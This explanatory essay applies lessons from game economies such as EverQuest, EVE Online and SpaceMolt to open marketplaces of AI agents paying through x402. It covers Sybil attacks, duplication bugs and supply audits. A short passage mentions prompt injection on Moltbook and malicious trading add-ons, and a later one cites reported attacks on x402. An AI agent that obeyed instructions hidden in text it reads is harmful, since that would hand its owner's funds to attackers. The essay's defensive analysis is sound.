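# Lessons from virtual-world economies and governance for open marketplaces of AI agents

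## Virtual-world economies and marketplaces of AI agents

A virtual world is a persistent online environment, usually a game, in which many participants hold property and trade. Players earn and spend a currency and accumulate possessions that other people want. The operator, the company or group that runs the world, writes the rules and can change them. An open marketplace of AI agents is a newer kind of market in which the buyers and sellers are programs. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a task over many steps and can act, including making payments, without approval for each step. Each agent has an owner, the person or firm that controls it and on whose behalf it acts. The marketplace is open if any owner's agents may enter without individual vetting.

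Game companies have run virtual economies for about four decades, while AI agents have been paying for things in noticeable numbers only since 2025. Operators of agent marketplaces face problems that game companies faced long ago, such as how to keep accurate records and how to tell fifty participants from one person with fifty accounts.

### Scarce goods, a currency and a ledger

Richard Bartle and Roy Trubshaw wrote the earliest multi-user dungeon, a text game for several players at linked terminals, in 1979. In 1985 Randall Farmer and Chip Morningstar made Habitat, which added graphics and an avatar for each user to control. When a player logged off, the world and the objects in it remained. This persistence is enough to make property possible, because a sword that will still exist tomorrow is worth owning today and has value to other players.

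Whether the sword is scarce is up to the designers, who could just as easily give one to everybody. Castronova (2002), in *On Virtual Economies*, one of the earliest economic accounts of these worlds, asked why players put up with the scarcity, and indeed pay for it. In most markets people pay to escape a constraint. In games they pay to have one. Castronova wrote the idea down as a simple function:

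S = αR − β(C − Ω)²

Here S is the player's satisfaction, R the reward on offer, C the difficulty, and Ω the difficulty that suits this player best; α and β are weights. Because of the squared term, satisfaction drops when the game is too hard or too easy. Castronova assumed this function and did not fit it to data. It implies that growth can make players less satisfied, because as they get richer their quests get easier, C falls below Ω, and the game becomes dull.

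Evidence that activity in virtual worlds amounted to an economy came from Norrath, the world of the game EverQuest, which had some 400,000 accounts in 2002. Counting new equipment and the skills that avatars acquired, Norrath produced as much as $2,000 per head a year. In a survey from the summer of 2001, about a third of adult players spent more hours there in a typical week than in paid work. Castronova called the output figure a pseudo-GDP and his measurement brief and limited, so the figure is better treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate. Virtual goods can be counted as output because, in ordinary economics, a good is worth whatever people will give up for it.

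Unlike in a national economy, every coin and sword in a virtual world is an entry in the operator's database, and the operator can add or delete entries at almost no cost. A government that props up a price has to buy the surplus and get rid of it, and one that holds a price down has to ration the shortage. An operator can delete the surplus or create the missing goods. Castronova therefore thought that price controls, which most economists reject, might be good policy in a virtual world. The same power also leaves players exposed to losses. Under Sony's licence for EverQuest, players waived all rights over what they did in the game, and someone whose possessions vanished through a coding error had no claim for damages.

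Game designers call a rule that creates new currency or goods a faucet, and a rule that destroys them a sink. A monster that drops ten gold coins when it dies is a faucet. A game-run blacksmith who charges five coins to mend a sword is a sink, because the coins cease to exist. A sale between two players is neither, since the coins only change hands. The money supply grows by the amount faucets create minus the amount sinks destroy.

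That sum is wrong if the code has a duplication bug, which lets someone create extra copies of money or goods. Suppose a player hands a sword to a friend and the server crashes after saving the friend's record but before saving the player's. When the server restarts, both records list the sword. Deliberately causing the crash to copy items is an exploit, the broader term for using a flaw in rules or code to gain something the designers did not intend.

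Players also trade virtual goods for money outside the game. In Castronova's example, a player sells a Flowing Black Silk Sash from EverQuest to a neighbour for $100 in cash, then both log in and one avatar gives the sash to the other. Castronova called this foreign trade, but the usual name now is real-money trading, the exchange of virtual goods or currency for ordinary money. Both neighbours are better off, but everybody else now plays alongside someone who bought what they are still trying to earn. Castronova regarded the damage to the game's atmosphere as a tragedy of the commons. Some companies banned the practice and others let it continue.

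When virtual goods can be sold for real money, automating the work of gathering them becomes profitable. In games, a bot is an account that a program plays, usually against the rules. For example, a script might cut down trees all night and sell the wood. The term does not transfer well to agent marketplaces, because every legitimate customer there is also a program.

### One purchase by an AI agent

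Suppose a developer has an agent writing software, and the agent needs a security scan of its code before it continues. The developer has already put $20 in the agent's wallet as a stablecoin, a digital token meant to hold the value of an ordinary currency. In practice this is nearly always USDC, a dollar token issued by the company Circle. Transfers are recorded on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers keep in sync and that no single marketplace can edit.

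The agent first has to find a scanner. Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol from Google, gives agents a common format for describing themselves and handing work to each other. Each agent publishes a card with its abilities and address, and the messages about a task, from the first request to the finished result, follow the same format. A2A does not establish whether the other agent does its work well.

ERC-8004, a blockchain standard for registering agents and recording feedback about them, addresses that gap. It has been live since 29 January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts. An identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that lists its services. A reputation registry holds scores from clients, with short tags for what each score measures, such as uptime. A validation registry is supposed to hold independent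 checks of an agent's work, though Xiong and colleagues found no working deployment of it by mid-May 2026. So the agent looks up a few scanners, compares their scores and picks one that charges two cents.

The agent now pays through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for an online service within a web request. The name comes from the web's status code 402, "Payment Required", which had gone unused for years. When the agent requests a scan, the scanner's server returns code 402 and a price. The agent signs an authorization for two cents and repeats the request with the signature attached. A facilitator, a service that relays such payments, checks the signature, submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network fee. The server runs the scan and sends back the result. Some developers had trouble with payments that failed at this point and, according to Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026)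 in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, responded by withholding the service until the transfer had settled.

Afterwards the agent may post a score to the reputation registry, and may attach proof that it paid. Neither step is compulsory.

Card fees are too high for this purchase. At the payment company Stripe's standard American online rate of 2.9% plus 30 cents, which Jin and colleagues cite, the fee on a two-cent scan would be about fifteen times the price. Unlike a card checkout, this purchase also happens with no person present. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain-tracing firm TRM Labs, points out that the agent signs the payment and the facilitator broadcasts it, so there is no natural place for a confirmation step or a review queue.

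The reputation check is open to a Sybil attack, in which one owner poses as many independent participants. The registry's code rejects scores from the wallets that control the agent under review, but it cannot detect other wallets that belong to the same person. The scanner's owner could therefore open twenty wallets and leave a high score from each.

The basic sequence also has no step that holds back the two cents until the scan turns out to be sound. Escrow would add one, because a third party holds payment or goods until both sides have performed. A developer who commissions a $500 program, for example, might leave the money with an escrow service, which releases it once the program passes its tests. Escrow is impractical for a two-cent scan. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), whose data cover 66 million x402 payments with a median of one cent, notes that escrow services with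 a paid evaluator can have minimums of around a dollar.

A purchase like this one also splits up the operator's role. Sony kept EverQuest's ledger, wrote its rules and could alter any account. In the agent's purchase, a public blockchain serves as the ledger, a public registry holds the scores, and a facilitator relays the money. The company that runs the marketplace may control little more than the catalogue and the order in which it lists providers. It cannot create a digital dollar, and it cannot reverse a settled payment by editing a database.

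### How much agents trade

The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced the payment protocol x402 in May 2025. By the third quarter of 2026, software had used it to make more than 138 million payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase incubated, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. Grigera Naón (2026) cites these figures from the analytics firm Chainalysis in *AI agents are on a shopping spree* and adds that more than 87% of the payments were for less than ten cents. A foundation with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard and Google, has looked after the protocol since July 2026.

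The sums are small. In the 30 days to early August 2026, Jin and colleagues counted 11.64 million x402 payments on Base worth $639,049, an average of about five and a half cents each. They also found 84,314 sellers and 16,892 buyers, or about five sellers per buyer, which is unusual for a market. In the spring, the trading firm Keyrock estimated that agent payments had totaled $73 million over twelve months. Fortune's *Coinbase pushes further into AI payments with new MCP for Base network* (2026) compared that estimate with Visa's $14.5 trillion a year, which works out to about $5 in agent payments for every $1 million that Visa handles.

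Even these figures overstate the trade, because a payment through x402 may not come from an agent and may go back to the payer. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, found that about 85% of payments on Base over 280 days were transfers within one wallet or one cluster of linked wallets. Hodge took the $52.7 million that had moved through x402 on three blockchains since May 2025 and removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. About half the money was left, and between 0.6% and 7.5% of that half, or $150,000 to $1.9 million, looked like spending by agents. The range is wide because a blockchain record does not distinguish an agent from an ordinary script. The true share may well be higher, because Hodge looked for payers whose amounts vary, which would miss an agent that buys the same thing at the same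 price every day.

Registrations are growing much faster than spending. Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 ERC-8004 identities on 3 August 2026. ASPERN's *Pulse*, a page on a little-known tracking site, showed 588,846 on 8 October, and ASPERN's *Where anyone was rated* showed 2,361,344 on 3 December. The site changed its label for the count between those dates, so part of the increase may come from a change in what it counts. Registration also doesn't mean that an agent works. ASPERN probed 2,520 agent hosts on 2 December and got a proper answer from 369. In May, Xiong and colleagues found that between 3% and 15% of registered agents, depending on the blockchain, had a valid file and at least one live service.

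### Origin and permeability

Virtual worlds and agent marketplaces differ in how they originate and in how separate they are from the outside economy. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) classify agent economies by these two properties in *Virtual Agent Economies*, a paper mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind. The first property is origin, meaning whether someone designs the economy or it arises unplanned as people adopt agents. The second is permeability, the extent to which the agent economy and the human economy can affect each other. They call any set of linked digital markets in which agents trade a sandbox economy, even when little separates it from the human economy.

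The two properties vary independently. A closed market that a laboratory built to test agents safely would be designed and nearly impermeable. At the other extreme, agents buy and sell in existing markets with no plan and no barrier. Tomašev and colleagues accept that this amounts to agents taking part in the human economy, and they expect it to happen by default. They worry about contagion, in which a crash among fast-trading agents spreads to people's savings and jobs.

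One of their examples shows how a designed economy with a partial barrier could work. Two personal assistants want the same holiday lodging for the same dates. One gives way, and the other compensates it in a currency that only agents use. The first later spends that currency on a request its user cares about more. Such a currency would only partly insulate the agents' dealings from the dollar economy. Tomašev and colleagues think a fully sealed sandbox would be useless, since its value lies in getting things done for people outside it.

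EverQuest fits the scheme as a designed economy with a leaky border. SpaceMolt, a space game whose players are AI agents, is similar, at least in its origin. Markets built on the x402 payment protocol are harder to classify, because engineers designed the protocol but nobody planned which sellers would appear or what they would charge. Their permeability is less in doubt, since the agents pay in dollar tokens and a seller's earnings are worth dollars on arrival. An x402 marketplace therefore begins open, and an operator who wants a barrier has to build one, whereas a game company begins with a closed currency and has to decide how much leakage to tolerate.

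A single operator may not be able to seal the border between an agent market and the wider economy. Tomašev and colleagues argue that permeability results from many people's choices and that no single actor controls it. In Castronova's example of the sash, a ban on selling virtual items for real money does not stop two neighbours from meeting and exchanging $100 for the sash. How much a leaky border matters depends on how much of the economy's activity passes through agent markets. Those on Base handle about $640,000 a month, so their collapse would, for now, hardly affect the wider economy.

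## Judging whether a lesson from games applies

A fix that worked in a game can fail in an agent marketplace even when both have the same problem, because the problem and the fix depend on different conditions. An operator who wants to borrow from games has to check both. The procedure has four steps:

1. Name the mechanism behind the failure, as a chain of causes that runs from a rule or a flaw to somebody's loss.
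2. List the conditions that the chain needs.
3. Check each of those conditions in the agent marketplace.
4. List what the remedy needs in order to work, and check that as well.

The first step is to check that the failure happened. Players often blamed inflation on gold farming, the business of producing virtual currency and goods to sell for real money. But *Understanding "Gold Farming" and Real-Money Trading* (Heeks, 2010) cites records showing that prices fell between October 2005 and June 2007 in EVE Online, a space game with many gold farmers.

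### The ban on bots

Many games ban bots because they exploit rules that reward repetitive tasks, such as killing the same monster over and over. A bot does this more cheaply than a person, even than the gold farmers Heeks describes, who earned about $150 a month working 10 to 12 hours a day. The bot's owner sells the proceeds, and other players have no monsters left to kill or find that their own loot is worth less.

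| Condition in the game | In an agent marketplace |
|---|---|
| A rule pays for repetitive activity | Holds if the marketplace gives something away, such as credit for each new account |
| A program does the work more cheaply than a person | Holds, but gives nobody an edge, since every participant is a program |
| The owner can sell the proceeds | Holds if the proceeds are dollar tokens or something that other agents will buy |
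| Other participants lose | Depends on the activity: a code scanner that works all night helps its buyers, but a swarm that claims all the free credit harms everyone else |

The failure therefore applies to giveaways but not to ordinary sales. The ban relies on a different assumption, that any account run by a program is abusive. This is mostly true in games, although bots are hard to detect. In an agent marketplace, the participants are themselves programs, so the ban would exclude all of them.

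SpaceMolt, the space game for AI agents, treats running several accounts as normal play, so its developers needed a remedy other than banning multiple accounts when one owner abused the rules. SpaceMolt's *We Have 700 AI Agents Playing a Game We Don't Really Understand* (2026) describes the case. The owner of a fleet called Kurarin had more than 100 accounts, and dozens of them blew up their own ships in waves because the game gave free equipment to anyone who respawned. After the developers patched the giveaway, the owner had the accounts kill one another to collect combat experience.

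To patch an exploitable payout, an operator only needs to control the rule behind it, as a marketplace does with its own sign-up credit. But the operator has to patch each exploitable payout that someone finds.

### Conditions that differ

A game operator can edit every balance. In Prosperous Universe, an online game about running space companies, attackers used a flaw to make an automated trader create roughly 10 billion units of a game currency. The developers explain in *Under Attack* (2026) that deleting the attackers' accounts also removed the funds in them. The money supply rose by less than they had expected. A marketplace operator could do the same with balances in its own database, but not with dollar tokens in a customer's wallet.

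Game companies also usually issue the currency. According to Scientific American's *What Can Virtual-World Economists Tell Us about Real-World Economies?*, around 2007 the maker of the virtual world Second Life managed the supply of its currency to keep the exchange rate with the dollar steady, while Entropia Universe fixed its rate at ten to the dollar. A marketplace that takes only stablecoins has no such policy to set, so lessons about managing a currency apply only once it issues its own credits or reward points.

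Players come for enjoyment, and Castronova's satisfaction function implies that they will pay for difficulty, whereas the owner of an agent wants a job done. A game can make goods scarce by making travel slow and still keep its customers, but a marketplace that added pointless delay would lose them. Heeks warns against mistaking such effects of the game for properties of virtual economies in general. But some of what happens in a game is closer to work, since players pay gold farmers to get through the dull parts for them.

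Agents act faster than people, and often faster than people check on them. In March 2026, SpaceMolt's inflation figure for components swung 231 points in six hours, and the developers learned of it from a daily summary. They could ignore the swing because the prices were in game currency. If the prices had been in dollars, an automatic limit would have had to take effect before anyone read the summary.

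Agents are easy to copy, so one person can supply much of a market's activity. In *Month Two* (2026), SpaceMolt's developers report that the number of events in the game dropped 56% overnight when the owner of the Kurarin fleet stopped playing. A hundred separate players would be unlikely to quit on the same night.

Copies of one model may also make the same mistake at the same time. SpaceMolt offers a small hint of this. A developer used Claude, Anthropic's model, to write a quest about a mysterious signal, and a player's Claude independently founded a cult with much the same mythology. That coincidence was harmless, but if a hundred buyers' agents misread a price list in the same way, their errors will add up, whereas the errors of a hundred human shoppers would partly cancel out.

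A con artist in a game has to persuade a person, but someone attacking an agent may only need to hide instructions in text that the agent reads, which is known as prompt injection. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook*, a single malicious actor was behind most of the prompt injection that researchers observed on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Attackers can also use add-ons. Fortune (2026) reported on 14 that posed as cryptocurrency trading tools and infected the computers that ran them.

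Some remedies for fraud depend on victims learning from a loss. In SpaceMolt, computer-controlled pirates send fake distress calls under the names of real players, and the developers say that rescuers fall for them every time. They also say that the agents do not remember earlier sessions, which may explain why the trick keeps working. An operator who plans to rely on warnings or experience should first find out whether customers' agents remember past dealings.

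Losses in an agent marketplace are in real money from the first incident. Game losses can be too, and Heeks thought the unsanctioned trade in virtual goods might well exceed $1 billion. But a game company can often release a feature first and fix it later. SpaceMolt's developers, for example, released 685 versions in about six weeks. A marketplace operator who does the same needs a way to repay customers who lose money before a fault is fixed.

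### The dispute over virtual economies as evidence

Researchers have long disagreed about whether ordinary economics applies to virtual worlds. Vili Lehdonvirta, an early scholar of virtual economies, wrote in a 2005 paper quoted by Heeks that macroeconomic theories "are not applicable in the virtual context" and that anyone analysing a whole virtual economy would need new concepts. In 2003, Castronova had asked only for "slightly different tools and approaches".

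Heeks went further than Castronova and argued that standard economic models fit gold farming with little change. In less than two decades, the trade went from barter between players to small-scale production for sale, and then to wage labour, offshoring and automation. Similar changes in physical-world farming took many centuries. Economies of scale, exchange rates and poor information explained much of the firms' behaviour, although Heeks thought that development economics might suit online games better than mainstream economics.

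Lehdonvirta and Heeks disagree less than they seem to. Lehdonvirta objected to macroeconomics, but the same 2005 paper applied the economics of transaction costs to individual trades. Heeks's best evidence comes from an industry whose members worked for money, where standard economics ought to fit most easily. That evidence supports carrying over lessons about what people do for profit, but it does much less to answer Lehdonvirta's doubt about whole economies.

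Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, told Scientific American that it was hard to know what to make of results from virtual worlds because nobody was running controlled experiments. A virtual world runs only once, and everything in it changes at the same time. Cowen added that most people in virtual worlds play for fun, while people in other markets need the money to live on.

Eyjólfur Guðmundsson, the economist hired by the makers of EVE Online, replied that economists already learned from artificial markets, such as the electricity-trading simulations that the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith ran after California's energy crisis. That only partly answers Cowen's point, because EVE, unlike Smith's simulations, was not a controlled experiment.

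A case from EVE shows why the control matters. The developers accidentally put too much of a rare mineral, zydrine, into a new asteroid belt, and over six months its price fell to half the normal level. They then reduced the amount players could refine from other materials. Meanwhile, players began to stockpile zydrine, and the price levelled out. Guðmundsson took this as proof of a working market. It may well have been, but nobody can say how much the developers' change and the stockpiling each contributed.

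Cowen's objection applies more to remedies than to failures, so games are more useful to an operator for identifying possible failures than for finding proven remedies. One glut of zydrine is enough to show that a supply mistake can halve a price, but showing that the repair worked would require knowing what the price would have done without it.

### SpaceMolt as a test

SpaceMolt removes one of the largest differences between games and agent marketplaces, because its players are AI agents. Ian Langworth designed the game so that any AI tool can play and owners can coach their agents. It opened on 31 January 2026. The agents mine, haul, manufacture and fight across about 500 star systems.

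SpaceMolt's *Eighteen Days in the Cosmos* (2026) reports that the developers audited the game on the fourth day, then fixed 28 critical flaws in a single release, including weak login checks and transactions that could stop halfway. The team credits its own audit with finding these problems, so the 28 flaws are better evidence of hurried code than of the developers' plausible claim that the agents playing the game are excellent flaw-finders who never sleep.

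At first, an agent could sell ore to a computer-run station at a fixed price or trade with another agent docked at the same place and time, but hardly any agents managed to arrange such a trade. On 13 February the developers added an exchange where buyers and sellers post prices. The software matches the best price first and, when prices are equal, the oldest order. Six days later the exchange had matched 169,634 trades, according to SpaceMolt's *We Built an Economy in Six Days* (2026).

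The developers also gave each station an automated manager with a million credits and simple rules for buying what its factories needed. No player could yet make some of these goods, including an alloy, but the managers bid for them anyway. Within a day, 80% of every station's assets were tied up in orders that nobody could fill, and the stations had nothing left to spend on the ore that miners were bringing in. The developers then had the managers halve any order that went unfilled for too long and spend the credits elsewhere, which got money moving again within hours.

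Both the failure and the fix pass the four-step check for some agent marketplaces. The failure happens only when a buyer cannot tell that a product has no sellers, the buyer's budget stays committed while it waits, and there is no time limit. An agent using x402 pays only when it buys something, so its budget doesn't get stuck. A marketplace where agents post bids backed by escrow meets all three conditions. Whoever writes the matching rules can apply the fix, which only requires making orders shrink or expire.

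The game's statistics are harder to use. On 18 February the developers put the credits in circulation at 28.8 million, without saying what they had counted. A day later they gave a total of 179.9 million and specified that it covered wallets, storage and exchange escrow. The two numbers may measure different things, so they cannot show growth. Between the same two posts, the total for matched trades also jumped, from 30,940 to 169,634. Accounts rose from 1,663 to 2,304, although no earlier day had brought more than 394 registrations. Some of the earlier figures may have been out of date when the developers published them.

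The top 10% of players, counted by account, held about 90% of the wealth in February, 83% in March and 89% in April. The developers attribute part of a fall in median wealth to a wave of new bot accounts that held only their starting credits. An owner who opens a hundred accounts can therefore make wealth look more concentrated without anyone getting richer.

A swarm of agents directed by one person is evidence about how people use agents, but only weak evidence about what agents do by themselves. In SpaceMolt, an owner known as Brocktree had about 200 agents but made every real decision personally and left routine work to scripts, having given up on letting an AI plan for so many ships. All the agents' cargo passed through a single account that had not moved since the game's second day. In SpaceMolt's *Operator Spotlight* (2026), Brocktree guessed that any other player could name three to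 five of the agents. The developers noticed the swarm when they found that one owner was using about half the month's server bandwidth.

That has begun to change. *Dispatches from the Void*, the SpaceMolt developers' list of posts, includes a later case in which one session of Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the code for a fleet of 154 ships, flew them without human control, and reached eighth place on the wealth board. A member of the development team set it up, so it is more a demonstration than an example of a typical player.

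The economy has changed too, so findings from February describe a simpler market. By July, players had built their own stations and the game's empires had started to collect taxes that had existed only on paper, as the developers describe in SpaceMolt's *The Site Got a Console. The Galaxy Got Bigger* (2026).

*AetherWraith Wrecked a Station. Then the Economy Moved* (2026), an analysis by SpaceMolt's developers, describes what happened after one player wrecked a station belonging to a faction called Ironlight Combine in August. Over the next 23 hours, Ironlight mobilized 196.6 million credits, about sixteen times its recent pace. The average price of steel plate more than doubled because Ironlight bought up the cheap offers and then the expensive ones, but other buyers paid almost the same as before. Aluminium ore became more expensive for everyone, but across 126 actively traded items, the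 prices that others paid were generally flat or lower.

An operator who looked only at average prices could have mistaken one buyer's spree for general inflation. Recalculating the average without the largest buyer is a simple check, and it should work in any marketplace where the operator can tell which accounts belong to the same owner.

SpaceMolt cannot show how agents behave when a successful fraud pays in dollars, so finding little serious theft there would not be reassuring. It also cannot test a marketplace whose operator lacks control of the ledger, because SpaceMolt's developers can change any rule or balance. Its agents are also oddly generous. They announced rare finds on the forum and put ore up for sale when hoarding might have earned more, and volunteers have run more than 1,500 rescues of stranded ships. The developers attribute some of this to companies training the models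 to be helpful. Agents told by their owners to maximize profit might behave differently.

Nearly all the evidence comes from the developers, who write their posts with Claude and warn that they cannot verify every anecdote. Their trade figures also seem inconsistent. They reported 1,076 direct trades between players in March, but in April they described three trades in a month as a start.

### Google DeepMind and EVE Online

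A larger study of agents in a game economy is in preparation. EVE Online's maker, long known as CCP Games, bought itself from its parent company for $120 million in 2026 and became Fenris Creations. Google DeepMind has invested an undisclosed sum in the company and plans to use EVE Online for research, according to heise online's *Eve Online*.

*From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) describes research that will start in an offline copy of EVE Online, away from live players. The research will then move to EVE Frontier, a related game with programmable structures, to study how people and agents coexist. DeepMind would consider putting agents into the live EVE Online only once their capabilities are mature. Moufarek and Bolton want to develop agents that keep learning, remember over long periods, plan months ahead, and handle negotiation and economics among many participants.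 They reported no findings in August 2026.

An offline copy could in principle answer Cowen, because researchers could run the same economy twice with one rule changed. DeepMind has not announced such experiments, and its stated aims concern agents' abilities more than market design. The copy would also lack the thousands of people whose trading shapes EVE's economy. EVE Frontier would put people and agents in one world, which is closer to an open marketplace, but Moufarek and Bolton give no date for that stage.

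## Preventing duplicated money and goods

Lessons about duplication carry over from games to agent marketplaces more easily than most, because duplication depends on how software updates its records. A database flaw that lets a person withdraw the same balance twice also lets a bot or an AI agent do it.

### How copies arise

Two requests that arrive at almost the same moment can create money. Suppose an account holds 100 credits, and the marketplace handles a withdrawal by reading the balance, checking that it is large enough, paying out and writing the new balance. The owner sends two requests for 100:

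1. The first request reads a balance of 100.
2. The second request reads a balance of 100.
3. The first request passes the check, pays out 100 and writes a balance of 0.
4. The second request, still working from its earlier reading, also pays out 100 and writes a balance of 0.

The owner now has 200. The account looks normal, since 0 is the right balance after somebody withdraws everything. Programmers call this kind of bug a race condition.

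Property can also be duplicated when one server transfers it to another. Ultima Online, an early large online game, split each copy of its world among several area servers. When a character crossed a border, the next server received a copy of the character and all its belongings, and the first server then deleted the original. Ultima Codex's *Tim Cotten on The Time the "Ultima Online" Team Burned Down Dupers' Houses* describes how Cotten, later a developer of the game, met two players in 1997 who were passing chests to each other as they ran across a border. When the timing worked, each player ended up with a copy of the chest and its contents.

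Restoring a backup can also undo a transfer on one side only. Suppose A sends B 50 credits and their accounts are in separate databases. If A's database fails and the operator restores a backup from before the transfer, A gets the 50 credits back and B keeps them too. According to Cotten, Ultima Online players combined the border bugs with tampering just before each morning's backup and shutdown.

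Ultima Online's players copied gold as well. Simpson (1999), in *The In-game Economics of Ultima Online*, blames an obscure server fault, possibly the one at the borders. The programmers discovered the fault quickly, but counterfeiting was rampant for the first several months. News of a cheat could reach every subscriber within hours, and often only one programmer understood the code well enough to fix it. Estimates of the inflation ranged from hundreds of thousands to millions of times, too wide a range to mean much. But players gave up on gold and resorted to barter. The damage was limited to the few game worlds that existed at the time. One designer complained that the counterfeiting had also "destroyed the 'experiment'", because nobody could still tell whether the original economic design worked.

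Money can also appear when a number wraps around its limit. An unsigned 64-bit number runs from 0 to 2⁶⁴ − 1, or 18,446,744,073,709,551,615. Because it cannot be negative, subtracting 1 from 0 gives the maximum, much as an old car's odometer turned back from 000000 shows 999999.

This happened on 8 August 2004 in Kingdom of Loathing, a comic browser game whose currency is called meat. An item called the meat vortex could take meat from the player who used it. A player who had none and lost some ended up with a balance just under the limit. According to KoL Wiki's *Bugmeat*, the largest possible gain was exactly the 64-bit maximum, after a loss of one unit. KoL Wiki also records that until August 2024 the game capped balances at 4,294,967,295, the 32-bit limit. The developers presumably added that cap after the incident, since it would have made the largest gain about four billion times smaller.

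Players found the error themselves, and word spread the same day. *The Economics of Meat*, published in The Escapist, reports that prices of goods that had cost a few thousand meat rose to billions within hours. Players also found a second bug that day that copied items through the shared stores of player groups.

KoL Wiki's *Black Sunday* describes how the game's developer, Jick, removed the surplus without restoring a backup. A new character run by the development team detected exploiters and took large amounts of meat from them. To get them to spend the rest, a new shop sold access to a chat channel for 500 million meat and a useless accessory called Mr. Exploiter for a billion. A single balance at the 64-bit limit would have bought about 18 billion of those accessories, so the automatic removals probably eliminated most of the surplus.

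The cause of a later bug in EverQuest is less clear. The game's tradeskill depot, a store for crafting materials, let players copy items and gain huge amounts of platinum, the game's currency. MeinMMO's *The economy of a large, old MMORPG is currently being destroyed* reports that players had known of the bug for over a week and that a first hotfix did not fix it. Players publicized the bug in the official forum and in a video. The price of Krono, a tradable item that gives playing time, rose about thirtyfold, from 65,000 to 2 million platinum. These figures come from players and a YouTuber and include no total for the copied goods. Some exploiters gave platinum and Krono away, reportedly to make the copying harder to reverse.

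### EVE Online's starbase exploit

For about four years, EVE Online had a duplication bug that required neither a race condition nor a crash. Players could build factories at starbases. A silo supplied a raw material, a reactor turned it into something more valuable, and a second silo collected the output.

To save computing time, the software set a marker on the reactor if it had produced something in the past hour, rather than moving goods through it. The second silo added a batch to its stock whenever the marker was there. The software also skipped any reactor with nothing feeding it, because the programmers assumed such a reactor could never run. But a player could disconnect the supply from a reactor that was already running. The software then skipped the reactor and left the old marker in place, so the silo went on adding free goods (CCP Lilith, 2009, *War makes thieves and peace hangs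 them*).

The game's maker, then called CCP, learned of the flaw on 7 December 2008 from a player's report that had waited in the queue for five days, according to CCP's *Update regarding the Starbase exploit* (2008). CCP found 232 reactors producing free goods at 178 starbases. It concluded that the flaw had probably existed since starbases were introduced in November 2004, although players used it only on a small scale until 2007.

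CCP estimated the proceeds at 6 to 12 trillion ISK, the game's currency, or roughly two to five days of trade on EVE's market. The effect on particular goods was much larger. Engadget (2008) reported a company estimate that the exploit accounted for 35% of the market in ferrogel, the worst affected material.

For years, the free goods did not stand out in market statistics because demand for ferrogel was growing anyway and the additional supply looked like ordinary growth. That changed only in mid-2008, when the exploiters expanded and the quantity traded rose quickly while the price fell.

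Engadget's *Rumored four-year, multi-trillion ISK exploit in EVE Online* (2008) reported a banned exploiter's anonymous claim that CCP had known about the bug all along. CCP's own investigation gives the claim some support, because it found two player reports from October 2005 and one from October 2007. Staff had treated each as a technical problem affecting one player, and they closed a resulting bug report because testers could not reproduce the fault. There is no sign that anyone at CCP understood what the players had reported.

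Once the programmers knew the cause, they wrote a database query to list every running reactor that reported output with nothing feeding it. The query used data the game already held, and CCP could have run such a check routinely without knowing of any exploit.

### Defences in the software

The standard defence against races and half-finished transfers is a transaction, a group of changes that a database makes either completely or not at all. In the withdrawal example, the database would read the balance, check it and write the new balance as one step, and make the second request wait until that step finished. The second request would then read a balance of 0 and fail. In a transfer, the sender's loss and the recipient's gain take effect together, and a crash halfway through cancels both.

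Transactions are harder to arrange when the two records are on different servers or one is on a blockchain. The operator can first lock the item so that the sender cannot use it, then release it to the recipient only after both sides have confirmed. A failure may leave the item locked but will not duplicate it.

A transaction does not prevent wraparound, because the database saves whatever number the code computes, even a wrong one. The code has to reject any subtraction larger than the balance, and a cap on balances limits the damage if somebody forgets that check.

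Unique request numbers prevent duplicate payments when an agent retries. An agent that gets an error message after sending a payment cannot tell whether the payment failed or only the reply did, and if it tries again it may pay twice. Cash App, a payment service, requires its clients to attach a unique number to each payment and repeat that number when they retry. If a payment with that number already exists, the service does not create another. Services eventually delete these numbers. The payment company Stripe does so after 24 hours, according to http.dev's *Idempotency-Key*, so an agent that resumes a stalled job two days later should first check whether the original payment went through.

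Serial numbers help with goods that are not interchangeable, such as software licences or rare swords. A database can reject a second item with the same number. If the two copies are on different servers, a nightly comparison will find them. Serial numbers would not have stopped the EVE exploit, because each free batch was newly made and would have received its own numbers.

A test server is a separate copy of the system with worthless money, where the operator can deliberately cause crashes and send simultaneous requests. Such tests can be quick. In *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 facilitators, the services that relay x402 payments, using test networks where they could. Their automated checks took less than ten minutes per facilitator.

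Outsiders will still find flaws that the operator has missed, and a reward gives them a reason to report a flaw instead of exploiting it. Li, Wang and Wang (2026) reported the flaws described in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* to Coinbase through HackerOne, where many companies pay for such reports. The reward has to be attractive compared with what someone could earn by exploiting the flaw. Two of the seven groups behind the EVE exploit sold their proceeds for real money, and in an agent marketplace the proceeds may be dollars from the start. A reward also does not help if nobody investigates the report. CCP received three reports without paying for them, but did not recognize the exploit from any of them.

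### The supply audit

Whatever the cause of a duplication, an operator can look for its effect on the total supply. For any currency or type of good:

opening stock + issued − destroyed = sum of all balances

The operator calculates the left side from the logs of faucets and sinks, and the right side by adding up the accounts. The two calculations have to be independent, because if the operator works out "issued" from the change in balances, the equation will always hold.

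Suppose a marketplace opens the day with 1,000,000 credits, issues 50,000, and logs 30,000 as destroyed. The destroyed credits include withdrawals, because withdrawn credits leave the system. Two of those withdrawals were for 100 credits each, from an account that held only 100. The balances should add up to 1,020,000, but they add up to 1,020,100 because the marketplace logged 200 credits as withdrawn while the account fell by only 100. The difference of 100 is the amount the owner should not have received.

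The sum has to include credits in escrow, in open orders and in transit, all counted at the same moment. The operator should also apply the same equation to individual accounts, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the total. If one customer loses 100 credits by mistake and another gains 100 by mistake, the total is still correct.

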